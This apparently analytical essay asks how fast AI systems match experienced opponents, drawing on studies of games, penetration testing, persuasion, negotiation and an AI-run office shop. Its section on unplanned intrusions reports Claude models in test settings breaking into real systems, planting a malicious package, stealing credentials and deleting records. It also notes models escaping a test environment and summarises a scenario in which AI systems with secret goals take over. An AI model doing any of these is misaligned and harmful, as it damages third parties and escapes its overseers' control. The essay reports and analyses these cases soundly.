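StarSkirmish comes closer to real competition than Slay the Spire, whose enemies follow the game's rules and are not trying to win a tournament. Models write programs, called bots, to play StarCraft: Brood War, in which each side gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's buildings. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave nine models one hour each to write a bot. They started with a bot that could only gather minerals, the code of three simple demonstration bots, and two software libraries for analysing maps and simulating fights. They could play practice games and read reports on them, but had no internet access.

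Each model did this five times, and each finished bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents, ten of which were competitive bots written by people. Astra had the best overall score, but it won only 7% of its games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. That win rate corresponds to being about 450 Elo points behind.

The one-hour limit makes the 7% hard to interpret. The hour had to cover reading the starting code, planning, programming and practice, while the human programmers had no such deadline. McPheeters noted in *StarSkirmish Bench*, which covers an earlier version of the test, that the best models benefit significantly from more than an hour. The 7% therefore measures how far a model gets in an hour, and it could rise a good deal with a day or a week. But the test was also easier than a real tournament in that it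 used only three maps, each for two players.

StarCraft is also more familiar to these models than an ARC-AGI-3 game, because people have been writing about its strategy for decades. The models mainly lacked experience in turning that knowledge into a bot that could beat these opponents, so they seem to have lost more from lack of practice than from lack of knowledge about the game.

The number of practice games a model played against the seven strongest opponents predicted its score better than anything else McPheeters measured. Astra began playing them early in the hour, while its bot was still losing. Some weaker models rarely or never did. This fits the idea that even a good reasoner needs to play strong opponents, but the comparison covers only nine models, and the better ones may simply have been better at choosing how to practise. Claude Fable 5.1 practised almost entirely against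 weaker bots and still scored 37%, about the same as Opus 5.5. Giving every model the same number of practice games against the same opponents would separate the value of practice from the ability to choose it.

The models were tested against the same opponents they had practiced against. A model could therefore gain by learning the habits of Stardust in particular, and the scores don't show how its bot would do against a strong bot it had never met. The opponents' human authors also could not rewrite their bots in response, so the test covers the defenders' first encounter with a newcomer that has had an hour to prepare.

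Among the nine models, scores in StarSkirmish correlated at only 0.26 with a general index of AI ability, on which Astra tied for fourth. The scores matched results in competitive programming more closely. With so few models, the low correlation could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the best model overall will be the best at a particular game.

### Lying and voting

Werewolves is a party game of hidden identity in which opponents talk to each other. Two of the six players are secretly werewolves and know each other's identity, while the four villagers don't know who the werewolves are. Each night the werewolves choose someone to kill. Each day the surviving players speak in turn and then vote to execute one player. The villagers win if they eliminate both werewolves.

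He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, used such games to measure how much experience transfers. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Werewolves and two similar games, and tested it on those and on three others that it had not practised. The number in a model's name gives its size in billions of weights, and the opponent, Gemma-3-27B, was nearly seven times as large. Training had two stages:

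1. The model learned to imitate winning turns by three stronger players, one of which was Gemma itself.
2. It then played one seat in a team against Gemma, with copies of its earlier self as teammates. After each batch of games, training made the choices from its wins more likely and those from its losses less likely.

The second stage took 180 rounds of 288 games, or nearly 52,000 games. A person who played ten a day would need 14 years.

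| Model | Wins against Gemma in the three training games | Wins in the three other games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 33% | 39% |
| The same, with written advice from GPT-5 | 42% | 43% |
| The same, after imitation | 57% | 40% |
| The same, after imitation and practice | 81% | 54% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after imitation and practice | 81% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 42% | 46% |

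The last two rows come close to testing whether experience can beat general ability, although the two models played Gemma rather than each other. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did far better than an untrained model 19 times its size in the games it had practised, but worse in the others. Size is only a rough stand-in for general reasoning, but the pattern is what one would expect if experience helps a lot in its own domain and much less outside it.

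Converting the win rates to Elo gives a rough measure of transfer. Training raised Qwen3-4B's rating by about 370 points in the games it had practised and 110 in the others, so about 30% of the gain carried over. That figure is probably too high, because He and colleagues chose to report the model after 180 rounds for its good results in the unpractised games. After 240 rounds, its win rate had risen further in the training games, to 86%, but fallen to 45% in the others. When they repeated the whole procedure, the second model won 81% of the training games and 38% of the others after 180 rounds, so it had gained nothing in the new games. Ten shorter runs, which they did not select in this way, averaged 75% and 46%. By the same calculation, about a sixth of their gain carried over.

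Even the unpractised games were not very new, since they were all games of hidden identity and people have written about them online. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) argue that results on a fixed set of standard games don't reliably predict how a model will behave in real markets and auctions, so they generate new strategic games by computer instead. Transfer to such generated games could well be smaller.

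He and colleagues also tried a new opponent, Qwen3.8-27B, and found that the value of practice depended on which side the model played. On the majority side, which has to find the hidden players, practice raised the model's win rate by about 16 points against either opponent. On the hidden side, practice raised its win rate against Gemma from 52% to 74%, but its win rate against Qwen stayed at 37.5%.

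A likely reason is that the majority learned to share information and vote together, which helps against any opponent. In Werewolves, the villagers united against a werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15 before practice, and won 36 of the 37. A hidden player, by contrast, has to fool particular opponents, and a lie that works on one may not work on another. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had similar success on the side that hunts the wolves. Their trained model won 72% to 96% of its games against a range of opponents.

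None of these opponents learned from one game to the next. A human group that met the same players every week would soon notice that they always voted together, and the werewolves could then join the first accusation to look like villagers. The tactics that transferred best between fixed opponents might therefore be among the easiest for a learning opponent to exploit.

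## General-purpose AI models against real opponents

Outside games, a model might face a company guarding its computers, a campaigner arguing the other side, or a customer trying to get something for free. Opponents differ greatly in how much they can respond. The author of an old cipher is dead and can't respond, many computer defences don't change once they are set up, and a customer can try a new trick every day.

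### Ciphers whose authors are dead

In the autumn of 2026, people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). One was an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals that gave the positions of French and allied troops. Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer, solved it with GPT-6 Astra in six hours and needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) adds that Astra worked from a single blurry scan. It both transcribed the symbols and broke the code, which would normally take two specialists.

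Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in mid-October that people had cracked most of the list with AI in about a month. He thinks some of the rest could take years to solve because there is less relevant data to work from.

A clever newcomer can do well at old ciphers. The right key turns nonsense into readable French, so a solver can usually tell at once whether a guess is correct, and the author cannot respond by changing the key, as the U-boats did in 1942. Schneier (2026) reports in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that Claude Fable 5.1 solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, and remarks that AI is good at tasks with lots of searching and testing. Readers of his blog linked to an attempted refutation. The cipher is only two lines long, so it may have more than one plausible reading.

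The human experts had not always tried hard to solve these ciphers. Church says many ciphers like his go unattended because historians have more important problems, and he credits AI mainly with persistence. But Tomokiyo describes some of the solved ciphers as difficult, long-standing problems, so neglect does not explain all of the success.

### Against professional penetration testers

Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their computers and report the weaknesses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these professionals with several AI agents at this work on a real university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 for at least ten hours' work and counted only the first ten hours of work from agents that ran longer. Each weakness earned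 points for its severity and the skill needed to find and exploit it.

The best professional scored 111 points, and an agent called ARTEMIS came second with 95, ahead of the other nine professionals. In ARTEMIS, one model directs others, and up to eight of them ran in parallel in this test, so it could follow several leads at once. By contrast, one professional noted a vulnerable server and never got back to it.

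A cheaper version of ARTEMIS, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 alone, beat five of the ten professionals. GPT-5 beat only two of them in OpenAI's own coding software, and none in a third set-up. Much of the agents' performance therefore depended on how people had designed the software around the model.

The agents made some beginner's mistakes. The better version of ARTEMIS reported 11 weaknesses, two of which were not real, while eight of the ten professionals reported no false ones. In one case ARTEMIS treated a redirect to the login page as a successful login. It also tended to report a minor weakness and move on, where the best professionals would have looked further.

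The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS had trouble spotting the pattern, not carrying out the attack. Klein's fire commanders had acquired this kind of pattern recognition through long experience.

However, the agents faced standing defences but no opponent who adapted, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short for work that usually takes a week or two. With so few people, the exact ranking could easily have come out differently. The models date from 2025 and are much weaker than today's.

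### Intrusions that nobody had planned

In 2026, stronger models broke into systems whose owners had no warning. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The testers had told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours without human guidance.

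In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had already disclosed how several of its models broke out of a test environment.

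These incidents show that a model can defeat real defences it has never encountered, but calculating a success rate would also require a count of failed attempts. The owners had no reason to expect the attacks, so they could not adapt to them. A defender who was watching might have stopped some.

The models were much worse at telling whether they were in an exercise or on real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it discovered its error, but usually carried on when researchers reran the episode. The instructions did not specify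 which systems were fair targets, but an experienced tester would probably have asked.

The attacks seem to reflect biased reasoning more than inexperience. In July, Anthropic first said the models had attacked because they believed everything was simulated. Anthropic now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Stronger hints that the system was real made little difference to what the model did until the evidence was unambiguous.

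If this is right, Mythos 5 knew enough to understand its surroundings but was too intent on finishing the task. More experience of computer networks would not necessarily fix that. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had given it internet access deliberately rather than by accident.

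### Debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader and gave the humans a chance to adapt. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with someone who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or a model. They compared the changes in agreement with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

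| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | Models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The losing debaters and canvassers were experienced and motivated. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

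The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. When each group is compared only with the models in its own study, the models' lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after.

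The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to the debaters' message length and speed, the models only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

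On this evidence, the models won because they could deliver more information, not because they reasoned better about the person they were talking to. Still, it is impressive that the slowed-down models equalled coached elite debaters. They had some help from other people's experience, since the researchers told them to use a strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments.

Those earlier experiments did not all favour AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined previous studies and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people (0.02 standard deviations). The result varied with the model, the subject and the form of the conversation, so the small average difference is compatible with a clear win for newer models in long text chats, where their speed matters most.

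The researchers also tested donations, since getting someone to pay is harder than changing an opinion on a form. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and let participants give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage if they were used to speaking to donors instead of typing.

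In all these experiments, the person being persuaded heard only one side. A rival campaign would have answered the model's claims and pointed out the false ones. The effects had also mostly faded when the researchers asked people about the policies again 5 to 10 months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

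### Campaigns that struggled to find an audience

Propagandists using general-purpose AI models have often reached few people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two campaigns whose accounts OpenAI closed in October. The Iranian operators generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. They did better with seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names, and one of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers.

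The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of their false claims spread so widely that officials denied them. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), their farthest-reaching operation began when they impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. A Polish member of the European Parliament responded to a news report about one event. The operation was mostly old-fashioned deception, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of the operators' work.

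The difference in attention helps explain the contrast with the experiments. The researchers had paid people to take part, and a typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, whereas a reader might give a stranger's comment under a post two seconds. The campaigns that placed stories in established media reached more people because those outlets already had readers who trusted them, which is consistent with Patel's argument about authority and trust.

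OpenAI and at least one publisher removed accounts or author pages once they knew. But Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studies influence campaigns, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which he thinks they would have struggled to do a few years earlier. If so, the model gave them a skill that a foreign writer might otherwise need years to acquire.

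### Models that haggle with each other

Two negotiators want different things, but both lose if they fail to agree. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which entrants wrote instructions for AI agents that then bargained with one another. Warmth was one of the main predictors of success, and dominant agents tended to get a larger share of the deals they reached. The competition didn't test how the agents would do against an experienced human negotiator.

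In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. The agents interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes, then made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without consulting the employees again. Anthropic also ran three more versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

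For the same item, Opus, the stronger model, got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Neither model had traded in this market before, and both worked from the same interviews, so the difference looks like a benefit of general ability, though Opus may also have learned more about bargaining in training.

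The people with the weaker model did not notice they were doing worse. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else did, and of 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the set of deals Haiku made. Opponents have little reason to adapt if they don't know they are losing. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change its results. But this was a friendly market among colleagues, and Anthropic says it did not try to make it especially adversarial.

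### A shop whose customers kept trying

In a trial that Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting prices and answering customers' messages. The staff immediately tried to make it misbehave. They talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It also sold other metal cubes at a loss and failed to take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

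The shop lost money, and the model did not reliably learn from its mistakes. When an employee questioned the 25% staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff, the model agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The AI shopkeeper could now always see what it had paid for an item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. These checks were procedures that people had written from the lessons of the first phase, not something the model had learned from its own experience.

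Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, another copy of the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two copies shared many blind spots, so the manager was a poor check on the shopkeeper.

Meanwhile, customers found new tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both models strongly supported the idea until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Someone else claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the manager, and the shopkeeper ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* found more ways to get things for free when Anthropic let them try the shop.

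Anthropic suspects that many of these failures came from training the models to be helpful, and better reasoning alone may not stop a model from giving in to every customer. It is hard to tell what improved the shop's results, because the models, tools and instructions all changed and the staff grew tired of asking for discounts. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the trials are better evidence of how people adapt to a model than of how well a model would run a shop now.

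### Record, feedback and adaptation

The fields differ in how much a model could have read beforehand, how soon it could learn whether an action had worked, and whether its opponent could change. The entries below are rough judgements:

| Contest | Written record | Feedback | Opponent's adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ciphers | Large for the language, small for the particular code | Seconds | None |
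| University network | Large for common software, none for this network | Seconds or minutes | None, since staff let the attacks through |
| Persuasion by text | Large for the policies, none for the individual | A reply within minutes | Rivals had coaching, but nobody argued back |
| Influence campaigns | Large for the subjects, smaller for particular editors | Days or weeks | Platforms and publishers removed accounts |
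| Trade among colleagues | A short interview with each owner | Within each negotiation | Within each negotiation only |
| Office shop | Little about the customers | Minutes for a sale, weeks for profit | Constant |

Models did best at ciphers, where feedback was immediate and the opponent fixed, and worst in the shop, where customers kept changing their approach. But the cipher-solving models were also more than a year newer than the first model to run the shop, so the table can't show whether the opponent or progress in AI explains the difference. Anthropic could help by letting the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters challenge a current model running a shop.

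Persuasion is a partial exception to the pattern, because the debaters had time to adapt and still lost. They learned from coaching how the model won, but they could not type 294 words in a second. Adaptation protects experienced opponents only when they can make an effective countermove.

### Why field reports can mislead

Attackers can choose their targets, which makes their successes look more impressive. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of getting into any one network and tries 300 similar networks independently. Its chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. News of an intrusion would make the model seem very capable, even though an average of 99 in 100 defenders would stop it.

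The people involved may also exaggerate. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and according to NPR they took credit for events they had not caused. AI companies have mixed motives, since a dramatic attack makes their product look both dangerous and powerful. In November 2025, *Fortune* reported that Anthropic said it had thwarted the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025).

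Other omissions make models look weaker than they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so it leaves out any that escaped notice. Many of those caught may simply be careless. Safeguards also hold models back in ordinary use. In the penetration-testing study, two of the agents found nothing because their models refused the task, although the same models did not refuse inside ARTEMIS. A score of zero can therefore reflect a refusal by a model capable of the attack.

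Even a company searching its own records can miss a successful attack. Anthropic first checked about 141,000 transcripts of its tests and overlooked the fourth incident. It later screened roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Most victims have far less complete records of what an attacker did, and some may not know they were attacked.

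## How long a smarter newcomer would need

An AI system that met an experienced opponent tomorrow might catch up in a day or two in one field and need several years in another. A simple formula shows why the range is so wide. Suppose the experienced player's skill rests on K informative trials, meaning trials that taught the player something. Four other quantities describe the newcomer:

- s is the share of those lessons it already has, through transfer from other domains or from written records.
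- e is its learning efficiency compared with a person's.
- n is the number of copies of it that practise at once and pool what they learn.
- f is the feedback rate, here the number of trials each copy gets per day.

The newcomer has K(1 − s) trials' worth of lessons left to learn and gets through e × n × f of them a day. The time it needs to reach parity is therefore about

T = K(1 − s) / (e n f).

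This is only an illustration. It assumes that every trial is equally instructive, although learning usually slows down, and that the newcomer can eventually learn everything the veteran knows. Nobody has measured all five quantities for any real contest.

### Two invented cases

Take an online game in which the veteran's skill rests on 10,000 informative games. The newcomer already has half of the lessons, learns three times as efficiently as a person, and runs as 100 copies that each play ten games a day. Then

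T = 10,000 × 0.5 / (3 × 100 × 10) = 1.67 days.

A person who plays ten games a day would need almost three years to reach 10,000. Most of the newcomer's speed comes from running many copies, since a single copy would need 167 days even at triple efficiency.

Now take a general whose skill rests on 20 campaigns. The newcomer again has half of the lessons and learns three times as efficiently, but there is one war, so there is only one copy's worth of experience to be had, and it brings one campaign a year:

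T = 20 × 0.5 / (3 × 1 × 1) = 3.3 years.

The newcomer is equally clever in both cases and starts with the same share of the lessons, but the war takes about 700 times as long. Thinking faster doesn't help, because the next campaign doesn't come any sooner. The newcomer also has to survive three campaigns against an opponent who knows more.

### Records, simulators and opponents who keep learning

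Better records can greatly shorten the wait. If the newcomer started with 90% of the general's lessons instead of 50%, it would need eight months instead of 40. But s is hard for a newcomer to estimate, because it can't easily list what its records leave out. If it believed it had 90% of the lessons but had only 50%, it would think itself ready after eight months, with four fifths of the missing lessons still to learn.

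A simulator can replace real trials if it is accurate. Suppose it teaches eight of the ten campaigns' worth of missing lessons almost at once. The other two must come from real war, which takes another eight months at four months each. If the simulator covers only five, the rest takes 20 months, and more runs won't shorten that. Realistic mock battles helped the American tank crews of 1991, but a simulator built on a false idea of the enemy could leave a newcomer worse off than no practice.

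The formula also assumes that the veteran has stopped learning. If the veteran gains g new lessons in each unit of time, and the newcomer has to learn those as well, the time becomes

T = K(1 − s) / (e n f − g).

In the online game, a veteran who plays ten games a day adds about eight minutes to the time the newcomer needs to catch up. In the war, both sides learn from the same yearly campaign, so g is 1 and the newcomer needs five years instead of 3.3. If it learned only as efficiently as the general, it would never catch up.

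An opponent can also abandon old methods, so earlier lessons stop being useful. That lowers K, but it lowers s as well if the newcomer's records mostly described the old methods.

### Parity is not a decisive advantage

At parity, each side has an expected score of one half. If nothing else changed, the newcomer in the online game would need another 3.3 days to add as many lessons as the veteran ever had, and the newcomer at war would need almost seven more years. As a lead in experience grows, each addition to it also adds less skill.

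Even a large lead in skill may not be enough to win, for reasons that the formula's five quantities don't cover. An amateur with an extra queen beat Stockfish nine times in ten, and real opponents can start with an even larger advantage in soldiers, money or allies. They can also join forces, copy what works, or refuse to fight.

### What is known about learning efficiency

The value of three for e was invented, but AI research now provides some evidence about it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. Each of the eight tasks gave a researcher, either a person or a model, 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor to get the best score. In a sample task, the researcher has to pick the most useful tenth of a large pool of raw web text in nine languages for training a small language model. The researcher only described experiments and interpreted results.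 The same AI programmer ran the experiments for everyone, which kept programming skill out of the comparison.

The 24 human experts had worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant literature first. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that needed 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 20 counted as twice as efficient. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

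In the invented war, an e of 2.3 would mean 4.3 years to parity, and the two ends of the interval would mean 8.7 and 2.3 years, so even a good measurement leaves a wide range. Applying this value of e to real war would be a mistake anyway, for several reasons.

The tasks had a clear, fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts used for comparison had still seen their scores. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment. Seldom repeating experiments would be a serious disadvantage in poker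 or war, where luck plays a much larger part. A model's efficiency relative to the experts often differed between tasks by a factor of ten or more, which suggests that e differs from field to field.

The measurement also mixes e with s. A model that has read most of the published work on machine learning needs fewer experiments partly because it can already predict many of their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and found that the best closed about half the gap between a crude guess and the most accurate prediction possible. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't have to run the experiment, so prediction is one way that reasoning and reading replace trials.

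Extra thinking may also help. When the researchers made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results, it used its computing time an estimated 1.38 times as efficiently, though the data are consistent with no gain.

Copies probably speed up learning less than the formula implies. *TasteVal* allowed one experiment at a time, and Jaffe and Sherburn point out that more computers can't replace more time. More machines only allow more experiments in each round, while a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results. If 100 copies learned only as fast as the formula predicts for ten independent ones, the online game would take 17 days to master instead of two.

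Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout. For a newcomer, this would mean that the time needed to match an expert falls quickly, but the lead after that grows much more slowly, so a decisive lead stays further off.

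Models do worse on less tidy research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. A newcomer to a domain has to work out which questions are worth asking before it can learn the answers efficiently. *TasteVal* supplies the question, so it probably gives too high a value for e.

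### Forecasts of very fast learners

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, expects e to rise very quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

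In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed, and Kokotajlo still gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change since then was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues turn this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches crediting AI with 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 = 1.74). Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

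The forecast relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before it was due to go public, and removed the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. But the forecast does not depend on the report alone. Lifland and colleagues tried several simpler extrapolations, including one based on the share of Anthropic's research that AI already carries out, and got dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

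*TasteVal* provides similar evidence. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's August model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues and that unmeasured parts of research judgement, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast.

AI research resembles the online game much more than the war. Experiments are quick and well recorded, many can run at once, and nature does not adapt to counter the researcher's moves. So the forecast of a superhuman researcher could easily be right and still be no guide to how long that researcher would need to beat an experienced general.

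The second forecast goes further, because "virtually all tasks" includes many in which feedback is slow. If AI research raised e from 3 to 300, the formula would put parity in the invented war at 12 days. But the newcomer would have to wait for the first campaign to end before learning from it, and one campaign may not contain all the missing lessons. To beat top experts at such tasks within months, an AI would need to learn nearly everything from records and simulation. Lifland and colleagues must therefore be assuming either that s is close to 1 in most fields or that K is small, meaning that experts' long careers taught them less than one would think. Either could be true. Solvers of old ciphers, for example, needed hardly any experience of ciphers. But evidence from AI research can't establish either assumption for war or diplomacy.

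### A takeover without a war

An AI might also gain power without ever fighting the general. Members of the AI Futures Project tried to describe how this could happen because, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), many people said there would be some sort of AI takeover without working out what it would look like. Their scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes the events period by period, with one ending in which development slows down and another in which companies and countries race.

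In the "race" ending, AI systems that secretly have their own goals become far more capable than people around the end of 2027. Governments and companies trust them, give them more and more control, and help them build factories full of robots. The American and Chinese systems make a deal with each other against humanity's interests. The systems kill humanity with biological weapons only in 2030, when they no longer need people.

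So even in a scenario by forecasters known for expecting fast progress, superintelligent systems take more than two years to get from superior skill to a decisive advantage. They spend most of that time gaining industrial capacity and authority, largely from their future victims. This is close to Patel's view that power comes from trust and authority, except that here people hand them to the AI. The experience that counts then becomes experience in seeming trustworthy to officials and customers, and a popular AI model gets millions of trials at that every day.

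A scenario is not evidence that its events are likely, because the whole chain can be improbable even when each step is plausible. Six independent steps with an 80% chance each would all happen about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). But a takeover could happen in other ways, so a low probability for one scenario doesn't make takeover itself improbable.

### From military skill to political results

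In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Alex Weisiger asks how a country that had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that roughly matches or exceeds human abilities across the board, could use it in war. Weisiger concludes that the advantages would be real but easy to overstate.

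Weisiger first argues that armies learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. In 1940, Germany conquered France after deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off the attackers in the Ardennes. Weisiger writes that an AGI might find the best gamble available but would still be taking a risk.

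Weisiger's argument is more convincing for war than for contests in general. The poker program Libratus lost many hands and still won its match, because a small edge adds up over many hands. A country fights few wars and may not survive a bad one, so it can't rely on luck to even out. Weisiger may also overestimate how unpredictable people are, since even champion poker players failed to mix their choices properly in a simple card game.

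AI-controlled drone swarms might overwhelm defenders, but he expects opponents to find countermeasures, as both sides in Ukraine do with jamming and netting. Modern firepower also destroys equipment so quickly that an army would constantly have to replace its drones and vehicles. What it could achieve would then depend on how fast its factories could supply them, which tactical skill can't change. A country with AGI might use it to build factories faster, but that would also take time, and an enemy could see the factories being built.

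Nuclear weapons are his strongest case. He finds it almost impossible to imagine a rational government trying to disarm a nuclear power as long as the weapons are easier to hide than to find and a single successful strike can do intolerable damage. An AI that could locate every missile might change the first condition, but the government would still have to trust the AI completely on a task it could never have practised for real.

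He thinks AGI would most plausibly outperform people at cyberattack. He doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless, partly because there is no reliable way into computers that are cut off from every network. Such computers can be breached, as when the Stuxnet worm got into Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant, probably on a USB stick, but one break-in like that is much easier to achieve than a thousand on the same day.

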